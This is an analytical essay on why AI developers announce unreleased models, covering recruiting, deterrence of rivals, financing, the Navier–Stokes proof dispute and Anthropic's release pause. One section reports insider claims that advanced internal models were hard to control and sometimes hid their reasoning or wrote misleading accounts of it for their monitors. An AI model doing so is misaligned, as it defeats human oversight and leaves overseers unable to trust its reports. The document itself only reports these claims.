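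Researchers also leave well-funded companies that lack a leading model and can't match the biggest pay offers. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, that the departures were more about money than anything else. The reporters suspected that a shortage of chips and a lack of products also contributed, and noted that the three would work under OpenAI's head of applications. Safe Superintelligence also lost a co-founder, to Meta. Some researchers want people to use what they build, which requires releasing it. Tulloch reportedly put off leaving Meta until it had launched Muse, its personal AI agent.

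### When staff make the claims

Employees also tell the public about unreleased models, sometimes to warn against them. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees who knew the models well feared that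 executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist.

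These claims deserve more weight than an executive's boast, because employees who talk to reporters risk their jobs, and those with shares could lose money if investors concluded that the best models would never go on sale. But two dozen people who chose to talk aren't a representative sample of either company's staff, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. The report is good evidence of a serious debate but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are, because it gives no test results that outsiders could examine.

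Announcing a model without releasing it could attract some recruits and repel others. Someone who wants to work with the most capable models learns which company has them. A safety researcher might see urgent work to do, or decide that managers won't listen. A candidate who cares mostly about the value of their shares might hesitate to join a company that can't sell its best product.

Events after earlier warnings don't settle the matter. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) covered a round of warnings in February, four months before Jumper moved to Anthropic. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, the same week newspapers linked Tulloch with the company. Fortune's coverage (2026) included a claim that the most senior employees were the most concerned. If that is right, Anthropic risks losing the people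 who would be hardest to replace. The November report is too recent to show up in any hiring data.

### Does hiring matter less when AI does the research?

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to TNW's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. The figure for September was above 90%, according to the company's October share filing. If models take over research as well, developers may need fewer people, and attracting recruits would become a weaker reason to announce a model.

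Developers aren't yet behaving as if this had happened. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that recruiting and personnel staff made up 9.2% of employees at six leading AI developers, a larger share than at the big technology companies. Those big companies still want experienced engineers, but far fewer beginners. At twelve of them, hiring of engineers was 11% below its 2019 level, while hiring of new graduates had fallen by about 65%.

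A shortage of chips could produce a similar pattern in research. Suppose Halden has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month, and each of its 100 researchers can prepare and run 5. They use half the chips, and one more researcher would add 5 experiments. If H4 lets each researcher prepare 20, they would have 2,000 ready each month but chips for only 1,000. Another researcher could then help only by choosing better experiments, not by adding more. Halden might hire fewer people but compete harder for those with the best judgement.

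It would also have reason to keep researchers whose work H4 could do. Anyone who helped to train H4 knows which methods worked and which failed, and could save Tarn months of experiments by moving there.

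## Do announcements deter rivals or make them work harder?

Tarn hears about H4 at the same time as investors and job candidates. It may abandon a similar project, carry on as before or speed up. Economic theory allows for all three, depending mainly on how far behind Tarn is and how much it can learn from the announcement. The largest AI developers have usually sped up in response to news of a competitor's progress.

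### Customers who wait

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied products that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as keyboards with a standard layout. The first buyers of a new, incompatible product have few fellow users, so an inferior old product can survive because it came first. An early announcement leads some buyers to wait, so the new product starts with more users and the old one has fewer.

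Suppose one company a month chooses an office assistant and then keeps it. Tarn's product is worth 1 for every customer it already has. Halden's is worth 8, plus 1 for every customer who has it or is waiting for it. If Halden launches without warning when Tarn has 12 customers, the next company compares 8 with 12 and chooses Tarn, as does every company after it. But if Halden announces its product when Tarn has 7 customers, and the next five companies wait, Halden's product is worth 13 at launch and Tarn's is worth 7. Halden wins the rest of the market. (Farrell and Saloner's buyers also look ahead to how each network will grow, which this example leaves out.)

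Tarn's seven customers are left with a product that nobody else will adopt. 賴 (2009) points out in *Notes on “Installed Base and Compatibility”* that an announcement can therefore make people worse off overall, even if it is true and the new product succeeds. The result also depends on trust. Levy (1996) notes in *Vaporware* that buyers in this model rightly believe every announcement.

Most AI customers have less reason to wait. A firm that pays by usage can work with Tarn's model today and switch when H4 goes on sale, and it gains little when other firms use the same model. Waiting makes more sense for a bank that is about to sign a three-year contract or rebuild its software around one supplier. Some of Halden's own customers may also put off buying its current model because a better one is coming.

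### Bluffing a competitor out of the market

Preannouncements can also affect competitors directly. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) examined 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% launched at least six months after being announced, and 22% at least a year after. Nearly half arrived more than three months late. Lateness alone doesn't show that a company was bluffing, since software projects often overrun.

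In one model, a company that announces an early launch date suggests that it can develop the product cheaply, which may persuade a competitor to stay out of the market. A company with high costs has an incentive to announce the same date even though it will miss it. Possible antitrust penalties for missed dates discourage this, which makes early announcements more believable.

For example, suppose Tarn must spend 5 to develop a bookkeeping agent that would earn 12 if Halden is slow to launch its own and 2 if Halden is quick. Tarn should stay out if it thinks Halden is more than 70% likely to be quick. Now suppose half of all developers in Halden's position are quick, and all the quick ones announce an early date. If a fifth of the slow ones bluff by announcing the same date, an announcement comes from a quick developer 83% of the time, and Tarn stays out. If half of the slow ones bluff, the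 figure falls to 67% and Tarn goes ahead, so bluffing works only while it is fairly rare.

Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, also finds that bluffing can be a rational strategy when only the company knows whether it has a product. The possibility of a bluff can hurt consumers even when the product exists.

In Levy's own model, damage to a company's reputation doesn't always prevent false announcements. A company may be able to launch an upgrade early, a little later or much later, and customers don't know which. When customers are trusting at first but react harshly to a broken promise, a company that can launch a little later tells the truth, because it would lose trust by lying just before its launch, when it stands to earn most from customers' anticipation. The slowest company still lies, because by the time customers find out, it has won enough of them to make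 its existing product more attractive to the next ones.

AI developers often avoid this test by giving no date. OpenAI never published a target date for Astra, so it couldn't miss one. But an undated claim gives competitors less reason to leave the market, since they can't tell how long they have. Antitrust law isn't much of a threat either. According to Levy, a preannouncement breaks US antitrust law only if it is knowingly false and helps the company gain, keep or use market power.

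### Raising money can help the competition

A developer that needs money may have to show its results to people who could help its competitors. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models companies that are racing to innovate and know more about their own prospects than investors do. The paper assumes that a company can prove its quality only by revealing something directly useful to its competitors. In an earlier version (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980), the company sells new shares to pay for the research.

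Suppose Halden needs 10 for research and will then be worth 40. Investors who have seen no results value it at 20 and demand half the shares, which leaves the existing owners with shares worth 20. If Halden reveals enough to prove its strength, Tarn catches up a little and Halden is worth only 34. But investors then want just 29% of the company for their 10, and the existing owners keep 24. They gain from disclosure as long as helping Tarn lowers Halden's value by less than 10.

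Halden would therefore knowingly help its competitor, because cheaper funding is worth more to it than secrecy. A company doesn't face this choice if it has enough cash or can show its results to a few investors in confidence, which is easier before it lists on the stock market.

AI developers can also give evidence of a model's strength while helping rivals less. A mathematical proof produced by the model may convince investors without revealing how the developer trained it. Competitors still learn that such a model is possible and what it can do.

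### Who speeds up and who gives up?

An announcement can change how hard a competitor works even if it reveals no method. In a model by Gordon (2004), companies can reveal that they have reached the middle of a research race without passing on any knowledge. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) explains that this has a drawback, because the news may spur on a competitor that has reached the same stage. A competitor further back may give up instead.

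A small example shows how the same news can either deter a rival or make it work harder. Halden and Tarn are racing to finish a model worth 100 to whoever finishes first and nothing to the other. Each has at most two steps left. Working steadily costs Tarn 36 and makes it as likely as Halden to complete the next step. Sprinting costs 58 and makes it three times as likely as Halden to do so. If Tarn has one step left and Halden has two, Tarn loses while working steadily only if Halden completes the next two steps. Tarn therefore wins 75% of the time, for an average gain of 75 − 36 = 39. The other figures are calculated the same way.

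| Steps Tarn has left | Steps Tarn thinks Halden has left | Average gain, steady | Average gain, sprinting | Tarn's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 39 | 36 | Work steadily |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 17 | Sprint |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 26 | Sprint |
| 2 | 1 | −11 | −2 | Give up |

Suppose Tarn believes that Halden has two steps left, and Halden then announces that it has only one. If Tarn also has one step left, it goes from working steadily to sprinting. If Tarn has two steps left, it was sprinting because the race seemed even, and it now gives up. The example assumes that Tarn chooses its pace once and that Halden doesn't respond, but *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites earlier work with the same general pattern, in which companies are most willing to increase their research effort when they are close together.

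Gill's own model adds the help that an announcement gives. Each company has an intermediate result of quality *x*, between 0 and 1, and must pay *c* to develop it into a product. The product's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between *x* and 1, so it averages (1 + *x*)/2. If both companies finish, competition leaves each with only a fraction *α* of its product's value. A company facing a committed competitor should therefore continue only if

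*x ≥ 2c/α − 1.*

With *c* at 0.4 and *α* at 0.6, the threshold is one third. Suppose Tarn's result is 0.2. Tarn would gain 0.2 on average if it had the market to itself, but lose 0.04 if Halden also finished. An announcement that convinces Tarn that Halden is committed should therefore make Tarn quit.

But Halden's result is 0.8, and Tarn can learn from the announcement. If Tarn can close half the gap between their results, its own rises to 0.5, which is above the threshold, and it stays in the race. In this example, the announcement deters Tarn only if it lets Tarn close less than about 22% of the gap. Gill finds that a leader may therefore publish moderately good results and keep its best ones secret.

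Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that the first company to make a breakthrough reveals it at once when research is hard, but that companies never reveal breakthroughs when research is easy. This makes sense if a competitor facing years of costly work is easier to discourage than one that expects to succeed soon.

Patent data provide some evidence that companies try to deter each other. *Deterrent Disclosure* (2019) found that patent applicants in more competitive industries chose to disclose their inventions earlier. The pattern also held when changes in import tariffs altered the amount of competition. But the finding is about what companies disclose, and doesn't establish that their competitors gave up. Patents also give inventors legal protection that an AI developer doesn't get by publishing a test score.

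Gill suggests Boeing as a possible case of deterrence. In December 2002 Boeing announced the concept for a new airliner, which became the 787 Dreamliner, and the next month it said the plane's development name signalled the company's commitment to building it. Airbus, Boeing's one close competitor, was not deterred and launched the A350 in response. The 787 was due in 2008 but entered service in 2011.

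In AI, competitors may not know how far ahead a developer is until it releases a model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which competitors can observe a company's internal abilities only after a lag. An announcement shortens that lag. In the paper's race, research by any company also adds to a shared risk of disaster, so whether an announcement makes rivals speed up matters to people outside the companies too.

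### The rumour that reached OpenAI

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the best-documented case of an AI developer responding to news of a competitor's unreleased work. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. It set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. The model was four days into training and already far better at mathematics than its predecessors. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes Sam Altman's later explanation: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

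OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some groups tried to prove that a smooth flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

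The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the argument into a machine-checked proof. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, five days after launching the weaker GPT-6 Astra.

The rumour was about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and it was wrong. They had shown that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but they hadn't solved a Millennium problem. Buckmaster says the project was a personal collaboration and that neither employer was involved.

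Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built solutions that break down by layering infinitely many well-behaved ones, but the force they needed was too irregular to meet the prize's conditions. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI models, including OpenAI's, to make the force smooth for the Euler equations. They had a machine-checked proof by 22 August and planned to spend more time making it readable.

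### Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's reply

Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to correct the rumour, and received an offer of computing power and a request for details. Three days later he spoke to OpenAI researchers, who told him that their model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He says they first told him they had simply given the model the problem statement, but he learned during the conversation that a whole team had been trying different approaches. He also says they eventually agreed that they sent their first prompt only after news of his work reached the company.

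He suspected that the news had influenced OpenAI's approach as well as its decision to start. According to Scientific American, he alleges that after OpenAI learned what he and Alpöge were doing, it concentrated on the version with an outside force, which other mathematicians had often ignored. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and says he got no answer.

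The conversation was also about credit. Simon Willison, a programmer who summarised both sides on the day of the announcement, writes that OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster publish first or write the paper on its result, but didn't want Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says the demand to exclude Alpöge came from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He and Alpöge released their results late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. One of their papers was so rough that Buckmaster called it "AI slop" and apologised for it.

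OpenAI denies using the pair's work. It says that its researchers and agents saw none of it before publication, and that nobody looked up the pair's user data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. It acknowledges that the pair were first to the Euler result with an outside force. Its own Euler result has no outside force, and it says the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI also says it contacted the pair to offer a joint release because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too.

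Neither account settles how much OpenAI learned. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck told reporters OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's. The magazine also reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. That similarity could have come from a leak, or from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, since OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta found that the people involved gave conflicting versions of their conversations, but both sides agree that the rumour prompted OpenAI's effort.

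OpenAI had business reasons to respond quickly. 吕 (2026), in *刚劝行业刹车自己却猛踩油门，OpenAI在急什么？*, points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that OpenAI needed to convince investors that its models were still among the best. Two days before the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on developers to slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of checking, giving credit and passing on understanding.

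### How can a rumour guide a search?

Researchers choose between problems without knowing which ones they can solve. News that somebody has succeeded makes a problem look more promising, even if the news doesn't describe the method.

Suppose an attempt on any of six famous problems costs Halden 3, and a solution is worth 20. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, it brings in 2 on average, which is less than it costs. Then Halden hears a rumour that Tarn has solved two of the six with a similar model, but not which two. If Halden now gives itself a 40% chance on those two and still 10% on the other four, its average chance across the six is 20%. An attempt on any of them then brings in 4 on average, for a gain of 1 after the cost. If Halden also learns which two Tarn solved, it can try only those and gain an average of 5 on each.

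Knowing which answer was found also helps a rival. A mathematician who doesn't know whether smooth flows can break down has to try to prove both answers. OpenAI says it assigned agents to both. A mathematician who has heard that smooth flows can break down may save half the work. In Halden's case, that would cut the cost of an attempt to 1.5 and raise the gain to 6.5. A hint about the method would narrow the search further, which is why Buckmaster's claim about the outside force matters.

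The false rumour helped OpenAI because it made the company willing to try problems that its model turned out to be able to solve. If the model had been weaker, OpenAI would have spent the same money and found nothing.

AI makes this kind of response much faster. A mathematician who hears a rumour may need years to learn the relevant field, whereas OpenAI could assign thousands of agents within days. OpenAI put the cost of doing so in the millions of dollars. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens its agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every three and a half hours, so a developer of this size can afford to follow up many rumours.

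Willison sees the same thing happening in computer security. He cites the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who warned that a rumour of a flaw in a program is now enough for somebody to find it, by setting AI agents to search for it. A developer that announces a discovery but withholds the details may therefore keep them secret for less time than it expects.

### Answering a rival's launch

Developers also talk about internal models when a competitor has just released something better than their own products. Google released Gemini 3 to strong reviews on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Ashlee Vance on a podcast that OpenAI had internal models as good as Gemini 3 and would release them soon. In a memo to staff, Altman declared a "code red" and put off work on advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI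 released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

Chen's claim came too late to deter Google, which had already launched its model. It was more useful for reassuring customers, investors and OpenAI's own staff that they had no need to leave. Customers could test a new model themselves within two weeks, so the claim was riskier than most remarks about internal models. The memo gives a better idea of how a close competitor responds to a strong launch, because OpenAI moved people and money into competing with Google.

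In February 2023, Google announced Bard early in response to ChatGPT. Microsoft still presented its own AI search engine the next day.

Sora is a better test of deterrence, because OpenAI showed it ten months before releasing it. The first clips, published on 15 February 2024, were far longer and more convincing than anything other video companies had on sale, and OpenAI also published an outline of its method. The Chinese company Kuaishou and the American start-ups Luma and Runway still brought out much stronger video models that summer, months before customers could use Sora. The announcement didn't drive them away, but it may not have made them work harder either, because they were already working on video. The long wait did give them time to win customers who had seen what was possible and couldn't yet buy it from OpenAI.

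### When deterrence is likely

An announcement is most likely to deter a competitor that is far behind, would have to spend a lot of money it can't recover, and expects most of the reward to go to whoever finishes first. It also helps if the announcement shows commitment without revealing much about the method. A firm launch date helps too, because it lets a competitor work out whether it can finish in time.

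Few of these conditions hold between the largest AI developers, whose situation favors imitation. They are often only months apart, and they can reuse chips bought for one project on another. They can also earn money without being first, because customers will pay for a second good model, especially a cheaper one. A rival's benchmark score or solved problem gives them a precise target and, if they can reach it quickly, a chance to take back the attention.

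Smaller companies are easier to discourage. In 2024 Inflection AI and Character.AI, two well-funded start-ups, stopped trying to compete at the frontier. The cost of training and the departure of their leaders to Microsoft and Google explain this better than any one announcement, but both companies were in the position where theory predicts that bad news will hurt most. A start-up that sells software built on other companies' models may be even more exposed. Suppose Halden shows H4 building a complete accounts program. A five-person company planning to spend two years building one then has good reason to choose something else, even if H4 never goes on sale, because another developer will probably offer the same ability soon.

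Halden can therefore expect an announcement to discourage small companies more than the competitors it worries about most. It can help those competitors less by saying nothing until it is ready to publish the whole result. Buckmaster and Alpöge's news got out while they were still writing, when a competitor with far more computing power could use it to reach the larger prize first.

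## Does announcing a model weaken the pressure to release it?

Announcing a model can weaken the pressure to release it if the announcement earns the developer credit worth nearly as much as a release. This would probably only delay the release, because credit fades and an announcement can commit the developer to a launch. Nobody has measured this effect directly, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning about the developer's incentives.

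### Release, announce or stay silent

Suppose Halden has finished its model H4 and is deciding what to do with it next quarter. Releasing H4 would bring in sales and make it easier to raise money and hire, but it would also use chips, expose the model to copying and create liability. Announcing H4 without releasing it would give Halden some of the same help with fundraising and hiring, without those costs. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars for the quarter.

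| | Release | Announce only | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on sales | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Financing value | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Hiring value | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Diverted computing, copying and liability | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8.5 | 0 |

Halden's staff use H4 in all three cases, so the value of internal use doesn't affect the comparison.

If Halden had to choose between releasing H4 and staying silent, it would release the model, because 8 is better than nothing. But it can get 8.5 by announcing H4 without releasing it, so it does that instead. In this case, the announcement weakens the pressure to release.

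The announcement changes the decision only if the cost of release is between 8.5 and 17. Below 8.5, Halden would release H4 whatever credit it could get from an announcement. Before costs, a release is worth 17, so if the costs were higher than that, Halden would keep H4 even if nobody outside ever heard of it. With Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic's worries about misuse may have put the expected cost of release above the upper limit, in which case the publicity had no effect on the decision.

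Halden could also offer gated access. Suppose thirty firms pay enough to give Halden a margin of 2, and having them as customers raises the financing value to 8. With a hiring value of 1.5 and costs of 2.5, the total is 9, which is higher than for either announcing or releasing. A few paying customers can therefore further weaken the pressure to release, because Halden collects some revenue and gives investors better evidence without serving everyone.

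### How long does the credit last?

By the next quarter, investors have heard about H4 and may want to see sales. If the financing value of the announcement halves to 3.5, the announcement's total value falls to 5. Release is still worth 8, so Halden releases H4 one quarter later than it would have without the option to announce.

The delay can become permanent if a release loses value even faster. Suppose Tarn launches a similar model in the meantime, reducing the value of releasing H4 to only 4. Halden would keep H4 off the market and put its effort into selling a successor. Outsiders would see that H4 never came out, even though Halden had been under the usual pressure to sell something.

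Halden could try to renew its credit with a new proof or benchmark preview every quarter. The trouble is that investors are mostly paying for later sales. Those who backed Anthropic in May 2026, for example, already had its promise to release Mythos-class models. Suppose the financing value of announcing H4 is 10 times *p*, where *p* is the probability investors give to a release. Halden then prefers to hold H4 back if

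*10p + 1.5 > 8,*

which means that *p* must be above 65%. In the table, *p* is 70%.

So Halden can rely on announcements only while investors expect it to release its models. If they were certain it would release H4, it could collect 11.5 by withholding it. If they were certain it wouldn't, an announcement would bring only 1.5 and Halden would do better to release. Investors who understand this can't settle on either belief. In this simple game, the stable result is that they put the chance of release at 65% and Halden releases about that share of its models. Announcing models therefore lets it withhold some of them, but not all.

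For an investor who values H4 only for research, *p* is the chance that H4 leads to something Halden can sell later. The credit could then last much longer, though not for ever.

### When an announcement becomes a promise

Announcing H4 can also increase the pressure to release it. Customers who know that H4 is coming may put off buying Halden's existing model, H3. If this costs Halden 1 a quarter, the value of announcing falls from 8.5 to 7.5, and an immediate release is better.

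A launch date strengthens the effect by making it more attractive to wait until that date and much less attractive to wait any longer. Suppose Halden promises H4 by the end of March. Investors' greater confidence raises the financing value of the announcement to 9, so Halden gets 9.5 in the first quarter even after losing some sales of H3. If March passes without a launch, financing value might drop to 2 and hiring value to 1, while customers who are still waiting cost Halden 2 in lost sales of H3. Holding back would then be worth 1, compared with 8 for releasing.

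Developers have often kept promises of this kind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 twelve days after promising a model of its class, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks of Mark Chen's claim about its internal models. But these launches were probably well under way when the companies spoke, so managers may have already decided to release the models. A better test would be a case where a developer promised a launch, regretted the promise and went ahead because customers were waiting. Outsiders rarely learn enough about a company's plans to identify such a case.

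A developer that wants credit for a model without committing to a deadline can announce it without a release date, as OpenAI did with Astra. It can also tell people not to wait for the model, as OpenAI's researchers did when they announced their Olympiad result, so that customers have no reason to postpone a purchase. Such announcements are the most likely to weaken the pressure to release.

### What do AI researchers expect?

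For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 what companies would do with models that could significantly speed up AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

Twenty of the interviewees gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more qualified answer. Three of those six thought it would vary by company. The interviewees gave reasons on both sides, and the table shows how many transcripts contained each.

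| Reason | Favours | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security and the risk of copying | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for investment and revenue | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Release | 6 |
| Customers' specialist uses | Release | 4 |
| Secrets will leak anyway | Release | 3 |

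These reasons match much of Halden's calculation. One interviewee, formerly at a frontier company, argued that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries, which makes it expensive to use chips to serve customers. But the founder of a start-up thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because developers have to raise another $20 billion or so every year and need to show investors growing revenue.

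The founder's argument challenges the idea that credit can replace release. If investors want revenue growth, a solved theorem won't satisfy them for long. Field and colleagues didn't ask whether an announcement could meet the need for money, and that possibility isn't among the common reasons they found for keeping models internal. They count a culture of boasting about capabilities among the pressures that spread those capabilities to the public.

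The abstract of the same paper gives a higher figure, reporting that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. This statement is broader than the one behind the figure of ten out of 20, because it includes governments and systems that are good at coding but may not speed up AI research much. The word "increasingly" also allows for companies releasing some of these models and keeping others. A researcher who thought developers would sell weaker versions and keep the best for themselves could agree with the statement and still count as "nuanced" in the narrower question. Field and colleagues don't explain how the two figures fit together, so the figure of ten out of 20 is the safer guide to models that can do AI research.

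Neither figure is precise. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, a result of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 30% and 70%. The sample wasn't random, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some through personal contacts and deliberately looked for a range of opinions. They also used Claude to sort each transcript into a category, and they didn't calculate how closely two readers would have agreed on the themes.

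Events since the interviews have supported both sides. Anthropic is keeping Model 2 for its own staff, while OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale within five weeks of announcing it. One doctoral student in the study described how a developer could do both, by keeping a large model to itself and using it to teach the cheaper models it sells. In that case, the need for revenue forces the developer to release something good, but not necessarily its best model.

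### Could a developer keep quiet altogether?

Some people who study AI risk fear that a developer could secretly set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, at an accelerating pace. The developer would have reasons to hide it, since competitors might redouble their efforts if they knew, and a government might step in or take control.

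Three things have so far encouraged developers to work in public: their founders like launching products, a famous product attracts staff, and investors want to see users and revenue. The first two could weaken. A founder may change their mind when the stakes rise, and a company whose models do most of the research needs fewer recruits. The need for investors is less likely to weaken, because an intelligence explosion would require enormous computing power. As a rough guess, it would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, though it could cost far less or even trillions.

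Investors have already shown that they will supply sums of that size. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion from its stock market listing alone, enough to pay for about nine quarters of computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate of spending, though the money won't last that long because its spending is rising. But investors had seen its accounts and a product with very large sales. A company that had hidden its work from the start would have found it much harder to raise as much. Safe Superintelligence has come closest, raising about $3 billion.

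The need for money is therefore an obstacle to building up a large company in secret, but much less of one for a company that is already rich. Such a company could keep selling H3 and use the income to run H4 in secret. If the crucial period lasted only a few months, the company might not need to raise money before it ended.

An announcement would solve the developer's money problem but give up secrecy. In the original example, Halden gained 8.5 by announcing H4. Suppose the news that H4 can do AI research would also lead Tarn to spend heavily to catch up, costing Halden 6, and lead officials to impose restrictions that cost it another 4. Announcing H4 would then leave Halden 1.5 worse off than saying nothing. So the developer with the most to gain from keeping a model unreleased may also be the least willing to announce it, and public announcements would be a poor guide to what models such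 companies have.

### Use the model or sell it?

A developer could also make money from H4 without letting anyone else use it. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from the technology newsletter Big Technology, argues that the right strategy depends on the size of the developer's lead. A developer with a long lead should sell access at a high price. If several developers are level, access becomes cheap and the profit comes from products built on the models. A developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its newest model to itself for a while and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older models.

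For example, suppose five companies that make accounting software would pay Halden a total of 4 for access to H4. Halden's own accounting program, competing with theirs on equal terms, would earn 2, for a total of 6. If Halden keeps H4 to itself, it gives up the 4, but its program is far better than the others and earns 9. Halden makes more by withholding H4 until Tarn sells the five companies a model that is just as good. Then Halden's program earns only 2, and Tarn collects the money for access.

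If Halden uses H4 only to write the accounting program, customers never use the model, and the chips that would have served them stay available for research. But if the program sends every question to H4, customers are using the model through an app, which is a form of general release, and Halden needs those chips to serve them.

Trading is an extreme case, because an advantage in predicting prices loses value when others share it. If Halden alone can spot certain mispriced shares, it might make 10. If it sells H4 to a second firm, the two will bid against each other and might make only 6 between them. Halden would earn more by trading alone, or by giving one firm exclusive access for a high fee.

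These examples assume Halden can run an accounting or trading business as well as its customers can. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that developers know far less about other fields than the people who work in them, and so have strong reasons to trade with the rest of the world. A hospital or an engineering firm may find a use for H4 that nobody at Halden would have thought of. Halden would also have to hire managers and sales staff for every industry it entered, whereas selling access lets it earn money from all of them at once.

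Big Technology concedes that a developer that stopped selling its best models would probably wreck its income from access, which is a serious problem for a company about to sell shares. Sam Altman has rejected the idea of withholding them, saying of OpenAI's technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands". That is easy to say, and OpenAI's customers would be alarmed to hear anything else. OpenAI's releases are better evidence, and they suggest that the company still gains more from selling access to strong models than it would from keeping them to itself.

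This strategy reduces the pressure to release a model by replacing the revenue a release would bring, so Halden doesn't need public credit. It may prefer not to announce the model, since an announcement would warn the five accounting companies that Halden, their supplier, was about to compete with them.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed that it was holding models back. The disclosure offers a rare chance to see how a frontier developer's daily share price responds to such news.

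Press reports treated two decisions as one. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that Anthropic had also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". That pause pushed back some launches until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers. The training delay was due to last until at least January, but Anthropic published no end date for the release pause. It kept selling the models it had already released.

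Amodei gave safety and security as the reasons. He said no incident had prompted the training delay, which would give the company time to protect its models from theft and make them follow people's intentions more reliably. The classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. This limit suggests that the company wasn't holding the model back mainly to give its own researchers an advantage, since a company with that motive would be unlikely to restrict them.

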